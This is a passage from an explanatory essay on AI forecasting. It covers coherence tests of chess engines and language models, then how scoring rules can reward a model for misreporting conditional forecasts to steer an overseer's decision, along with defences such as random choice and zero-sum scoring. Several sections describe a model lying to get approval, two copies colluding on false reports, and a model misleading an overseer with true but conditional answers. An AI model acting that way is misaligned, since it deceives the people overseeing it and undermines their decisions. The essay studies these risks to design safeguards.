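If an overseer has worded her questions correctly, a clear violation proves that at least one report differs from the true probability, but it doesn't show which one. The weather forecasts would become coherent if the model lowered its forecast for a wet Monday from 50% to 33%, lowered the conditional forecast from 60% to 40%, or raised its forecast for two wet days from 20% to 30%. The three numbers give no reason to prefer one of these corrections. The trader's prices differ from all three forecasts, but they are the prices that guarantee the most profit and may be no closer to the truth on any single question.

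There is an exception when a forecast affects what it predicts, as with the payment system that engineers might repair. If savers withdraw their money only when a model predicts their bank will probably fail, a forecast of either 90% or 2% could prove accurate once published. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for cases where more than one forecast can be self-fulfilling.

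A violation also doesn't reveal its cause. The model may have misread a question, reasoned differently in separate queries or missed a logical connection. It may even have a strategic reason to be incoherent. *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability* (Border and Segal, 1994) analyses betting as a game between an oddsmaker and bettors, and shows that the oddsmaker's best strategy can include odds that violate the rules of conditional probability, even though such odds can expose the oddsmaker to a sure loss.

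Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming that consistency is easier for a model when it tells the truth. A violation could equally be a sign of bluffing, because a model that makes up its answers in separate queries can give the same 50%, 60% and 20% as one that has the right figures and misreports the last.

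## How coherent AI systems have proved to be

Researchers have run consistency checks on chess programs, forecasting models and models that make legal judgments. All of these systems sometimes contradict themselves, including some that far outperform people. The best current language models are nearly coherent when a question supplies all the evidence they need, but their separate forecasts of real events still conflict badly.

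### Chess

Chess suited an early test because programs already played far better than any person, and the rules determine when two positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates positions from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). They took 400,000 positions from a database of games and made changes that should not affect the rating, such as playing the only legal move. They also generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. The table gives the share of cases in which Leela's ratings disagreed by more than a given amount.

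| Change | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large disagreements were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White go for checkmate.

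When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But Fluri and colleagues found failures more easily with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the biggest disagreements. In the algorithm's first run, 0.09% of positions had a disagreement above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random positions. An overseer who tests only randomly chosen questions may therefore miss most of the worst contradictions.

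### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The same researchers gave 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
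| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on everything except Bayes' rule, the only check with conditional forecasts. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that more complex checks might keep exposing failures as models improve. However, the Bayes' rule check was much stricter. For negation, a strong violation meant that two probabilities added up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%. For Bayes' rule, the score was the square root of the discrepancy, so a gap of just over 4 points was enough. The Bayes' rule check also used only 51 sets of questions.

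Making a model obey one rule didn't make it obey the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its Bayes' rule violations from 58.8% to 68.6%.

In one test, researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. They then made each record better or worse in ten ways. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but granted it when the record was made worse. The researchers also tested a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its verdict only in close cases, but rewording the fact it relied on most reversed half of its findings of no violation.

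### The ten rules and the 2028 questions

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the ten rules described earlier. They used 242 market questions and 1,000 news questions, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended and by late August 2024. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed by the arbitrage metric.

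| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 58% | 52% |
| PARAPHRASE | 56% | 53% |
| CONSEQUENCE | 27% | 18% |
| ANDOR | 65% | 57% |
| AND | 24% | 23% |
| OR | 48% | 48% |
| BUT | 60% | 63% |
| COND | 41% | 66% |
| CONDCOND | 30% | 54% |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 47% | 45% |

The model broke the CONSEQUENCE and AND rules least, but these only set limits on the answers, so a model can more easily satisfy them by luck. The rules with conditional forecasts were not consistently harder than the others, which include NEGATION and PARAPHRASE, among the simplest possible rules.

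Paleka and colleagues also turned 900 questions about events up to 2028 into a benchmark of 3,000 checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark to test whether training a model to forecast also makes it more coherent. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, and rewarded it for accurate answers and well-judged probabilities.

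The average arbitrage metric on the 2028 questions fell from 0.031 to 0.026. AND improved by 75% and CONSEQUENCE by 67%, but COND improved by only 15% and CONDCOND by 3%. NEGATION got worse, rising from 0.043 to 0.063, so training a model to be accurate evidently doesn't ensure that it will satisfy even the simplest rule. A model would score about 0.06 if it gave both an event and its negation a 62% chance.

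### Forecasts of real events in 2026

The models in those first tests are now obsolete, but the faults persist in newer ones. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, as a forecaster with access to web search. GPT-5.1 answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Another model wrote related questions, including negations and sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and GPT-5.1 answered each separately.

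For an event and its negation, the mean squared difference between the total probability and 1 was 0.047, the square root of which is about 22 percentage points. For the sets of outcomes, whose probabilities should also add up to 100%, the corresponding square root was about 47 points. Most misses were probably smaller than these figures, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest ones. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers checked 50 examples of each kind by hand and found no errors.

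Random variation explains part of the incoherence. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs for each question, violations of the rules about totals fell by 42%. A model that searches the web separately for each wording of a question may also retrieve different articles and therefore give different forecasts.

In 2023, GPT-4's average miss on negation was 10 points. That was a plain average on different questions, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.1's 22 points, and it's hard to say how much forecasters have improved since then. But the newer figure doesn't support the idea that better forecasters automatically stop contradicting themselves.

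Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared 15 models on a narrower task. Each model received 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. The four basic ranges combine into 14 events. The researchers calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single forecast.

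The most coherent model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.002, so moving each forecast by no more than about 0.2 percentage points would have made its forecasts coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. In a further test, the researchers asked for forecasts of returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, given that the company was still listed. The average was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

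Most of the irrelevant remarks that Andrews and Sarkar added to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The worst remark increased incoherence roughly tenfold. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. But the incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one query. An overseer who asks related questions together may therefore greatly overestimate how coherent a model is when users ask them one at a time.

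### Reasoning from evidence in the question

Current models do better if the question contains the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked for conditional probabilities. One example concerns reports about whether a textile plant will close. Some newspapers are careful and others careless, and a model has to judge from their track records which kind each one is. The correct answers include:

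- a 25.8% chance that a newspaper called the Gazette is careful
- an 11.4% chance that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful
- a 37.4% chance that it will close if the Gazette is careless

By the EXPEVIDENCE rule, the overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. Potash asked for each number separately and measured the gap between the direct answer and the one implied by the others. The gap is in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

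| Model | Average gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The average gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. All seven models also passed simple checks on totals almost everywhere, whereas o1-mini's 2024 forecasts did not. The larger gaps came mostly from claims with several linked parts and evidence in words such as "usually". On these, Haiku's average gap was 0.80 and Gemini's was 0.64. When each question was asked in three wordings, GLM's contradictions mostly averaged out, but many of Gemini's remained.

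Some questions were about what would happen if someone imposed a condition, such as charging a battery slowly. The answer can differ from the success rate among batteries that technicians charged slowly if they tended to choose slow charging for better batteries. The models almost always accounted for this difference. In one exception, DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly, even though its answers to the component questions implied the correct figure of 60.5%.

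More reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and when different wordings of a question led the same model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. But some ability to reason before answering does seem to matter. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models update their probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. In one task, a model ran experiments to identify an invented protein, and the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities after each result.

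Without reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. When a formula existed, modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities, and they stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. If they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even on problems with no exact solution. They probably succeeded largely because the task included the probability of each result under each hypothesis, which a question about an election does not.

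Two other papers measured how closely models follow Bayes' rule when they update their probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models and those with better scores on general benchmarks followed it more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models updated approximately correctly at first but deviated more from the rule over long interactions, so a model that passes a short test may become less coherent in a longer one.

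### Coherence and accuracy

An overseer often can't measure accuracy in time, so coherence would be more useful to her if it predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average arbitrage metric with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with worse coherence violations also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
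|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

COND and CONDCOND have the strongest overall relationship with accuracy, which suggests that conditional questions are worth asking. But EXPEVIDENCE also uses conditional forecasts, and it has almost no relationship with accuracy here. On the news questions, forecasters that violated NEGATION more badly were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

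These correlations come from few forecasters, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. With a dozen independent forecasters, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.58 about one time in twenty, and the researchers examined ten rules on two sets of questions.

General ability also explains part of the pattern, because stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the coherence checks with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Those error rates correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlation was considerably stronger for COND, but only a little stronger for all ten checks together.

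Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship between coherence and accuracy in newer models. Their rankings of the 15 models by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have been trained on the stock returns they were forecasting, which could have distorted the accuracy ranking.

These tests give models no reason to mislead, so even a perfect correlation across models would be weak evidence about any one model's honesty.

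Comparisons within a single model are more useful for deciding which answers to doubt. In all seven models Potash tested, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers can't both be right if they disagree. When the two disagreed strongly, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, but the implied answer was usually worse for Haiku.

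A model can also appear coherent because its numbers carry little information. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a Qwen reasoning model factual questions that take two steps to answer, then supplied the answer to the first step. The remaining question is easier, so the model should be at least as confident in its answer as it was for the original question.

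When the researchers asked the model how confident it was, its answers broke this rule only about 5% of the time, mainly because they were almost always close to 100%. When the researchers instead measured confidence as the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer, the model broke the rule 31% of the time. Yet the second measure was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues note that agreement between attempts may not reflect what a model believes, so the violations could come from the measure itself.

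Correcting contradictions can make forecasts more or less accurate, depending on the method. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning on all the related questions. This cut violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When the small model couldn't read the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction when asked to reconcile the forecasts, but made the Brier score 4% worse.

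## Why a model may misreport conditional forecasts

The models in these coherence tests had nothing to gain from a false answer. A model can gain from one if an overseer scores its conditional forecasts and also uses them to decide what to do. She may ask what would happen under each of several actions, but she can score only the forecast for the action she takes. Because the forecasts influence her choice, the model can sometimes improve its score by steering her away from the best action.

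A model that uses its information to choose a false forecast is misreporting, not bluffing. It may do this just to get a good accuracy score, even if it has no preference about the outcome.

### A better score for a worse decision

Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), and Hudson retells their main example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). In the example, an overseer chooses between two actions. A good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. She takes the action with the higher forecast, and the model receives the logarithmic score for that forecast.

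| Model's report | Action 1 | Action 2 | She takes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | Action 1 | −0.693 |
| Understates action 1 | 20% | 25% | Action 2 | −0.562 |

If the model honestly reports 50% for action 1, the overseer takes that action, and the model's expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it instead reports 20% for action 1, she takes action 2, and the model's accurate forecast of 25% for that action has a higher expected score of 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. The lie halves the chance of a good outcome, but she never scores the 20% forecast because she never takes action 1.

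The model gains because the outcome of action 2 is easier to predict. An honest forecaster's expected score is worst at 50% and improves as the probability approaches 0% or 100%, so forecasting an almost certain disaster scores very well. If action 2 had only a 1% chance of a good outcome, an honest forecast for it would have an expected score of −0.056. The model could get the overseer to take action 2 by reporting that action 1 has a 0% chance of a good outcome.

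In Hudson's hospital example, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The model gets its best expected score by falsely reporting that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, and the model's accurate forecast of 90% has an expected score of −0.325. If the model honestly reported 20%, the hospital would give the care and the expected score would be −0.500.

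Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the overseer always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do, so she can use it without specifying how much she values each outcome. When there are two outcomes, such a rule gives an honest model the same expected score for an action with a 70% chance of success as for one with a 30% chance. If she is choosing between these actions, the model loses nothing by getting her to take the worse one. If the chances are 50% and 30%, the model raises its expected score by getting her to take the worse action.

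Things other than predictability can also tempt a forecaster to misreport. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. A market forecasts each developer's chances and pays traders for improving the forecast for the developer the manager hires. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, but one trader knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%.

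If the trader reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the trader earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If the trader pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and the trader is paid for correcting A's forecast from 60% to 70%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected gain is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.022. The trader therefore gains by steering the manager towards the candidate whose existing forecast was less accurate.

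An AI model trained only to predict past events has never been able to influence the events it predicts, so it may not learn to misreport its forecasts. Hudson lists several ways it still could. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models have the best records. A model might also learn to maximize its score on historical data and continue to do so when its forecasts can affect decisions.

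### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the overseer choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. She then divides the model's score by the probability of the action she took:

adjusted score = score for the action taken / probability of taking that action

Suppose the decision maker takes an action with probability d. The model receives a score for that action only if she takes it, and that score is multiplied by 1/d, so the two factors cancel in expectation. The total expected score is therefore the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if she had tried every one. The model can't improve this sum by changing how likely she is to take each action, so it does best to be honest about all of them.

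In the example above, suppose she takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An honest model's expected total score is −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If the model reports 20% for action 1, its expected score for that action falls to 0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.916, and its total falls to −1.478. The lie still persuades her to favour action 2, but it no longer raises the model's expected score.

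Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly optimal only if the overseer gives every action a positive probability of being taken. Their proof compares two models whose beliefs differ only about an action she will never take. Any given report has the same expected score under both models' beliefs, so no scoring rule can give each model a strictly higher expected score for its own honest forecast than for any other report.

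Small probabilities make the scores very large. If an action has a 1% chance of being taken, the overseer has to multiply its score by 100. In the example, if she takes action 2 and the outcome is good, this changes the model's score from ln 0.25 = −1.39 to about −139. These extreme scores average out for a model that only maximizes its expected score, but someone has to be able to deliver rewards or penalties that large. Suppose an overseer pays in money, would owe at most $100 before multiplying, and has a budget of $10,000. Every action then needs a probability of at least 1%, so with 20 actions she can take her favourite at most 81% of the time.

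The overseer must also carry out whatever action the random draw selects. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who occasionally hires the slower developer on purpose is "simply not credible". The problem is much worse if one action is releasing a dangerous AI system. If the model expects the overseer to refuse when that action is drawn, the action's real probability is zero, and the model can lie about its consequences without penalty. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that a model would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from very rare actions. When the stakes are low, though, each random choice also lets the overseer check a forecast she could not otherwise have tested.

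### Paying for good results

The overseer could instead ask the model what to do and reward it based on the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The overseer follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on the forecast and the actual outcome. If she pays a fixed share of her utility (the numerical value she places on the outcome), the expert does best by recommending the action that is best for her.

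A slightly more complicated payment also rewards an honest forecast. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 to the overseer and a bad one 0. A model that forecasts a probability r receives r shares in the outcome, for a total price of r²/2:

payment = r × (value of the outcome) − r²/2

If the true probability is p, the expected payment is pr − r²/2. This is highest when r = p, where it equals p²/2. In the earlier example, the model's expected payment is 0.125 if it recommends action 1 and reports 50%, but only 0.031 if it recommends action 2 and reports 25%. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule isn't symmetric. It pays the model more when the outcome is good.

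With more than two outcomes, the overseer learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule for rewarding an expert never rewards a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward accurate forecasts of only one thing about the recommended action, its expected utility. If the overseer values money in proportion to the amount, a model rewarded this way has no reason to reveal whether its recommended plan will certainly earn $10 million or has equal chances of earning $20 million and nothing. Rewarding the model for getting such details right would give it a reason to recommend actions with predictable outcomes.

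*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to the utility payment can make honest forecasts strictly optimal. The main difficulty is choosing the scale. A small accuracy bonus can't change the recommendation if the best action is clearly better than the rest, but it can if two actions are almost equally good, in which case the overseer loses little from the wrong choice.

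Rewarding a model according to the overseer's utility requires the overseer to put a number on every possible outcome. Hudson points out that this is often very difficult, and that some outcomes may change what the overseer values or her ability to report it. A model rewarded according to her reported satisfaction could gain by manipulating the report.

If the decision maker consults several experts, none of them can be allowed to profit from a bad result, which rules out the short selling that helps correct prices in ordinary markets. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that she can't generally pay experts according to how much their information changes her mind. Most importantly, she learns nothing from the payment about actions the model did not recommend.

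### Scoring models against each other

Hudson's solution needs neither random choices nor a numerical value for each outcome, but it does need at least two models. Each model's score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other models

where pᵢ is model i's forecast for the action the overseer takes, and s is a symmetric proper score such as the logarithmic score. With two models, each receives its own score minus the other's. The scores always add up to zero.

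If an easily predicted action improves every honest model's accuracy by the same amount, the differences in accuracy between the models don't change. In the Othman–Sandholm example, two honest models would each score −0.693 on action 1 and −0.562 on action 2 under the ordinary rule. Under the zero-sum rule, each would score 0 on either action, so neither has an incentive to favor action 2.

The overseer also has to decide what to do when the models disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, she believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If all the models know the true probabilities, she takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every model gives an honest forecast for that action. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no model can raise its expected score by changing its own report alone.

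The table shows how this works for two models, X and Y. Each pair of figures gives a model's forecasts for actions 1 and 2, which have true probabilities of 50% and 25%.

| X reports | Y reports | She takes | X expects | Y expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Action 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Action 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | Action 2 | −0.253 | +0.253 |
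| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | Action 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only X understates action 1, the overseer believes Y, takes action 1 and scores X's false forecast. If both understate it, she takes action 2, but either model could gain 0.223 by switching to the truth. If both overstate action 2, either could gain 0.253 by switching to 25%, because she would still take action 2 based on the other's 60% forecast. Only the honest reports in the first row are an equilibrium.

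In the general proof, an honest model's expected score is always at least zero, because no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, whichever action the overseer takes. Since the scores add up to zero, every model's expected score must be exactly zero in equilibrium. Hudson then shows that any set of false reports that led to the wrong action would let some model get an expected score above zero, as in the table.

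Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones of this form can work. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. The method is practical even with many actions because the overseer can ask for forecasts about two halves of the list, keep the better half and repeat, which takes only ten comparisons for 1,024 actions.

With two models, an overseer who doesn't want to ignore every pessimistic forecast can average their forecasts instead, as long as she judges gambles by expected utility or in a similar way. With three or more models, one honest model may be unable to move the average enough to change her decision. Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves that averaging still works if the other models can act together to exploit a liar.

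### Forecasts for actions the overseer rejects

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee about forecasts for actions the overseer rejects. A model can't gain by lying about these actions, but it usually doesn't lose either. In the example, both models could report 10% for action 2 instead of 25%. The overseer would still take action 1, and both models would still score zero.

Competition from Y can limit how false such a forecast is. If X's forecast for action 2 is bad enough, Y can report just over 50% for that action, get the overseer to take it, and still beat X on accuracy. Under the logarithmic score, Y gains from this if X reports less than about 8%, so X can report anything from about 8% to just under 50% without penalty. Under the Brier score, X can even report 0%, because Y's exaggerated forecast would be slightly further from the truth than X's.

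The overseer could get strict honesty about every action if, whenever the models disagree about any action, she chose one they disagree about. But two real models will nearly always disagree slightly about something, so she could take a terrible action because their forecasts for it differ by as little as a rounding error.

A safer option is to choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable. Under mild conditions on how she does this, the models have a strict incentive to be honest about every action with a positive probability. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, she never has to risk a catastrophic action or divide scores by tiny probabilities.

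Boeken and colleagues call conditional forecasts observationally correct if they are right for the actions an overseer might take after seeing them, and counterfactually correct if they are right for the actions she will then certainly not take. Hudson's random choice rewards only observational correctness. Random choice over all actions and zero-sum scoring are not interchangeable for an overseer who wants to know what would happen if she took an action she has ruled out. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a 2026 analysis of mechanisms for scoring advice that influences a decision, nevertheless lists both among several "interchangeable modules."

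### Models that know different things

Hudson's main results assume that every model has the true probabilities. If one model has better information than another, it can have the same incentive as the trader in the hiring example. Suppose a rival model puts developer A at 60% and developer B at 80%, while the better-informed model has the true probability for A, 70%. If the manager averages the two forecasts, the better-informed model can report 70% for A and 40% for B. The averages are then 65% for A and 60% for B, so the manager hires A, and the better-informed model's expected score is 0.022 higher than its rival's.

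This lie fails if the manager believes the higher forecast for each developer, but a different lie can succeed. If the rival's forecast for A is 50%, the better-informed model can report 81%. The manager then hires A, and the model's expected score is still about 0.047 higher than its rival's, because 81% is closer to the truth than 50% is. Hudson leaves the case where models have different information as an open problem.

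Two copies of one model would have almost the same knowledge, but they could also collude more easily. They can't raise their combined score, which is always zero. But if both want the overseer to take action 2 for some other reason, both can report 20% for action 1 without lowering either score. Either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth instead, which might lead a rival to break such an agreement. That gain is much less likely to sway two copies that reason in the same way and expect each other to give the same answer.

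### Toy experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probability of each outcome based on the action and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision-maker was more likely to take actions with better predicted outcomes. Hudson trained small models to predict the outcomes and let the training process account for each forecast's effect on the decision, so that a model could learn to steer it.

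One group of models trained in this way without any safeguard. In a second group, each model competed with an identical copy of itself. In a third, the two competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off, so that the forecasts differed slightly.

The models without a safeguard became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. But their average accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With either form of zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the decision-maker did better.

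In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer decisions. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influencing decisions. Training with two slightly different forecasts removed more of the steering, and removed it faster. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or restricted the decision-maker to actions with above-median expected utility.

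These results show that the incentive can shape what a network learns and that zero-sum scoring can counteract it. They are weaker evidence about advanced language models. The slightly different forecasts still came from one network, so they only mildly test what happens when models have different information. The networks also had no goal apart from their score.

### When the model wants a particular decision

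In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) examine a model that does have another goal, which is to get permission to act. The overseer grants permission if the model's forecast of success is high enough. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that she scores the forecast for accuracy whether or not she approves, so the method needs an outcome even when she refuses.

Suppose an overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the model as a 0.04 improvement in its Brier score. Reporting r when the true probability is p worsens the model's expected Brier score by (r − p)². A model that estimates a 45% chance of success will therefore exaggerate and report 60%, because this worsens its expected score by only 0.0225, which is less than approval is worth.

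The overseer can allow for this by raising the approval threshold to 80%. A model whose estimate is 60% is then just willing to report 80%, because the exaggeration loses it 0.2² = 0.04, as much as it gains from approval. A model with a lower estimate would lose more than it gained. The overseer approves exactly the actions she wants, but she doesn't get honest forecasts, because every model whose estimate is between 60% and 80% reports 80%.

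To get honest forecasts as well, she could keep the bar at 60% and subtract 0.04 points from the model's score whenever she approves, which cancels its gain from approval. Both methods require her to know how much the model values approval. If approval is worth more than 0.16 points to the model, raising the bar no longer works, because some models whose true estimate is below 60% would report 100%.

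## Forecasts about worlds that will not happen

All of these payments, including zero-sum scores, depend on an outcome, so the overseer can't use them to check a forecast of what would happen if she took an action she has ruled out for good. Before she looks for another way to check it, she has to be sure the model is answering the question she means to ask.

### Conditional and causal questions

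Suppose an AI lab finds warning signs before 20% of its releases. It delays 90% of the releases with warning signs and 10% of the rest. When there are signs, the chance of a serious incident is 50% without a delay and 30% with one. When there are none, it is 5% without a delay and 3% with one. The table shows what to expect from 10,000 releases.

| | Delayed | Incidents | Not delayed | Incidents |
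|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 1,800 | 540 | 200 | 100 |
| No signs | 800 | 24 | 7,200 | 360 |
| All releases | 2,600 | 564 | 7,400 | 460 |

Delaying a release lowers the risk of an incident whether or not there are signs. The incident rate would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4% if the lab delayed every release, and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% if it never delayed. But if an overseer asks how likely an incident is if the lab delays and if it doesn't, the truthful answers are 564 / 2,600 = 22% and 460 / 7,400 = 6%, which make delays look dangerous.

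The first pair of figures answers the conditional question of what to expect after learning that the lab has delayed. A delay is evidence of trouble, since 69% of delayed releases had warning signs, compared with 3% of the others. The second pair answers the causal question of what would happen if someone made the lab delay regardless of any warning signs.

The model that forecasts 22% and 6% is accurate, calibrated, coherent and honest. Its answers pass the EXPEVIDENCE check, because 0.26 × 21.7% + 0.74 × 6.2% gives 10.2%, the lab's overall incident rate. But an overseer who abolished delays because of these forecasts would raise that rate to 14%. A model could therefore deliberately lead her to abolish delays without saying anything false.

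*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds counterfactual worlds by drawing a diagram of what affects what, then changing one part and leaving the rest alone. In its example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The counterfactual version puts a six on every side of the red die and leaves the green die unchanged. The same diagram shows how a causal question differs from a conditional one. If we learn that the score is 12, we know that both dice show six, but writing 12 on the score sheet doesn't change either die. For the lab, we replace its rule for delaying with "always delay" and leave the warning signs as they were, which gives 8.4%.

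The overseer could also ask separately about releases with signs and releases without them, but this works only if she knows what else influences the lab's decision. If the lab decided by tossing a coin, a delay would not be evidence of anything, so the conditional and causal questions would have the same answer.

Language models may lean towards the conditional reading. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes them as predictors that treat a prompt as an observation and infer what probably led to it. If such a model reads that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it infers that the treasure is already there today. If it reads that a lab delayed a release, it infers that the lab had a reason. Potash found that recent models almost always distinguished the two kinds of question, but Potash's puzzles supplied the relevant evidence, which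 a question about a real lab usually doesn't.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

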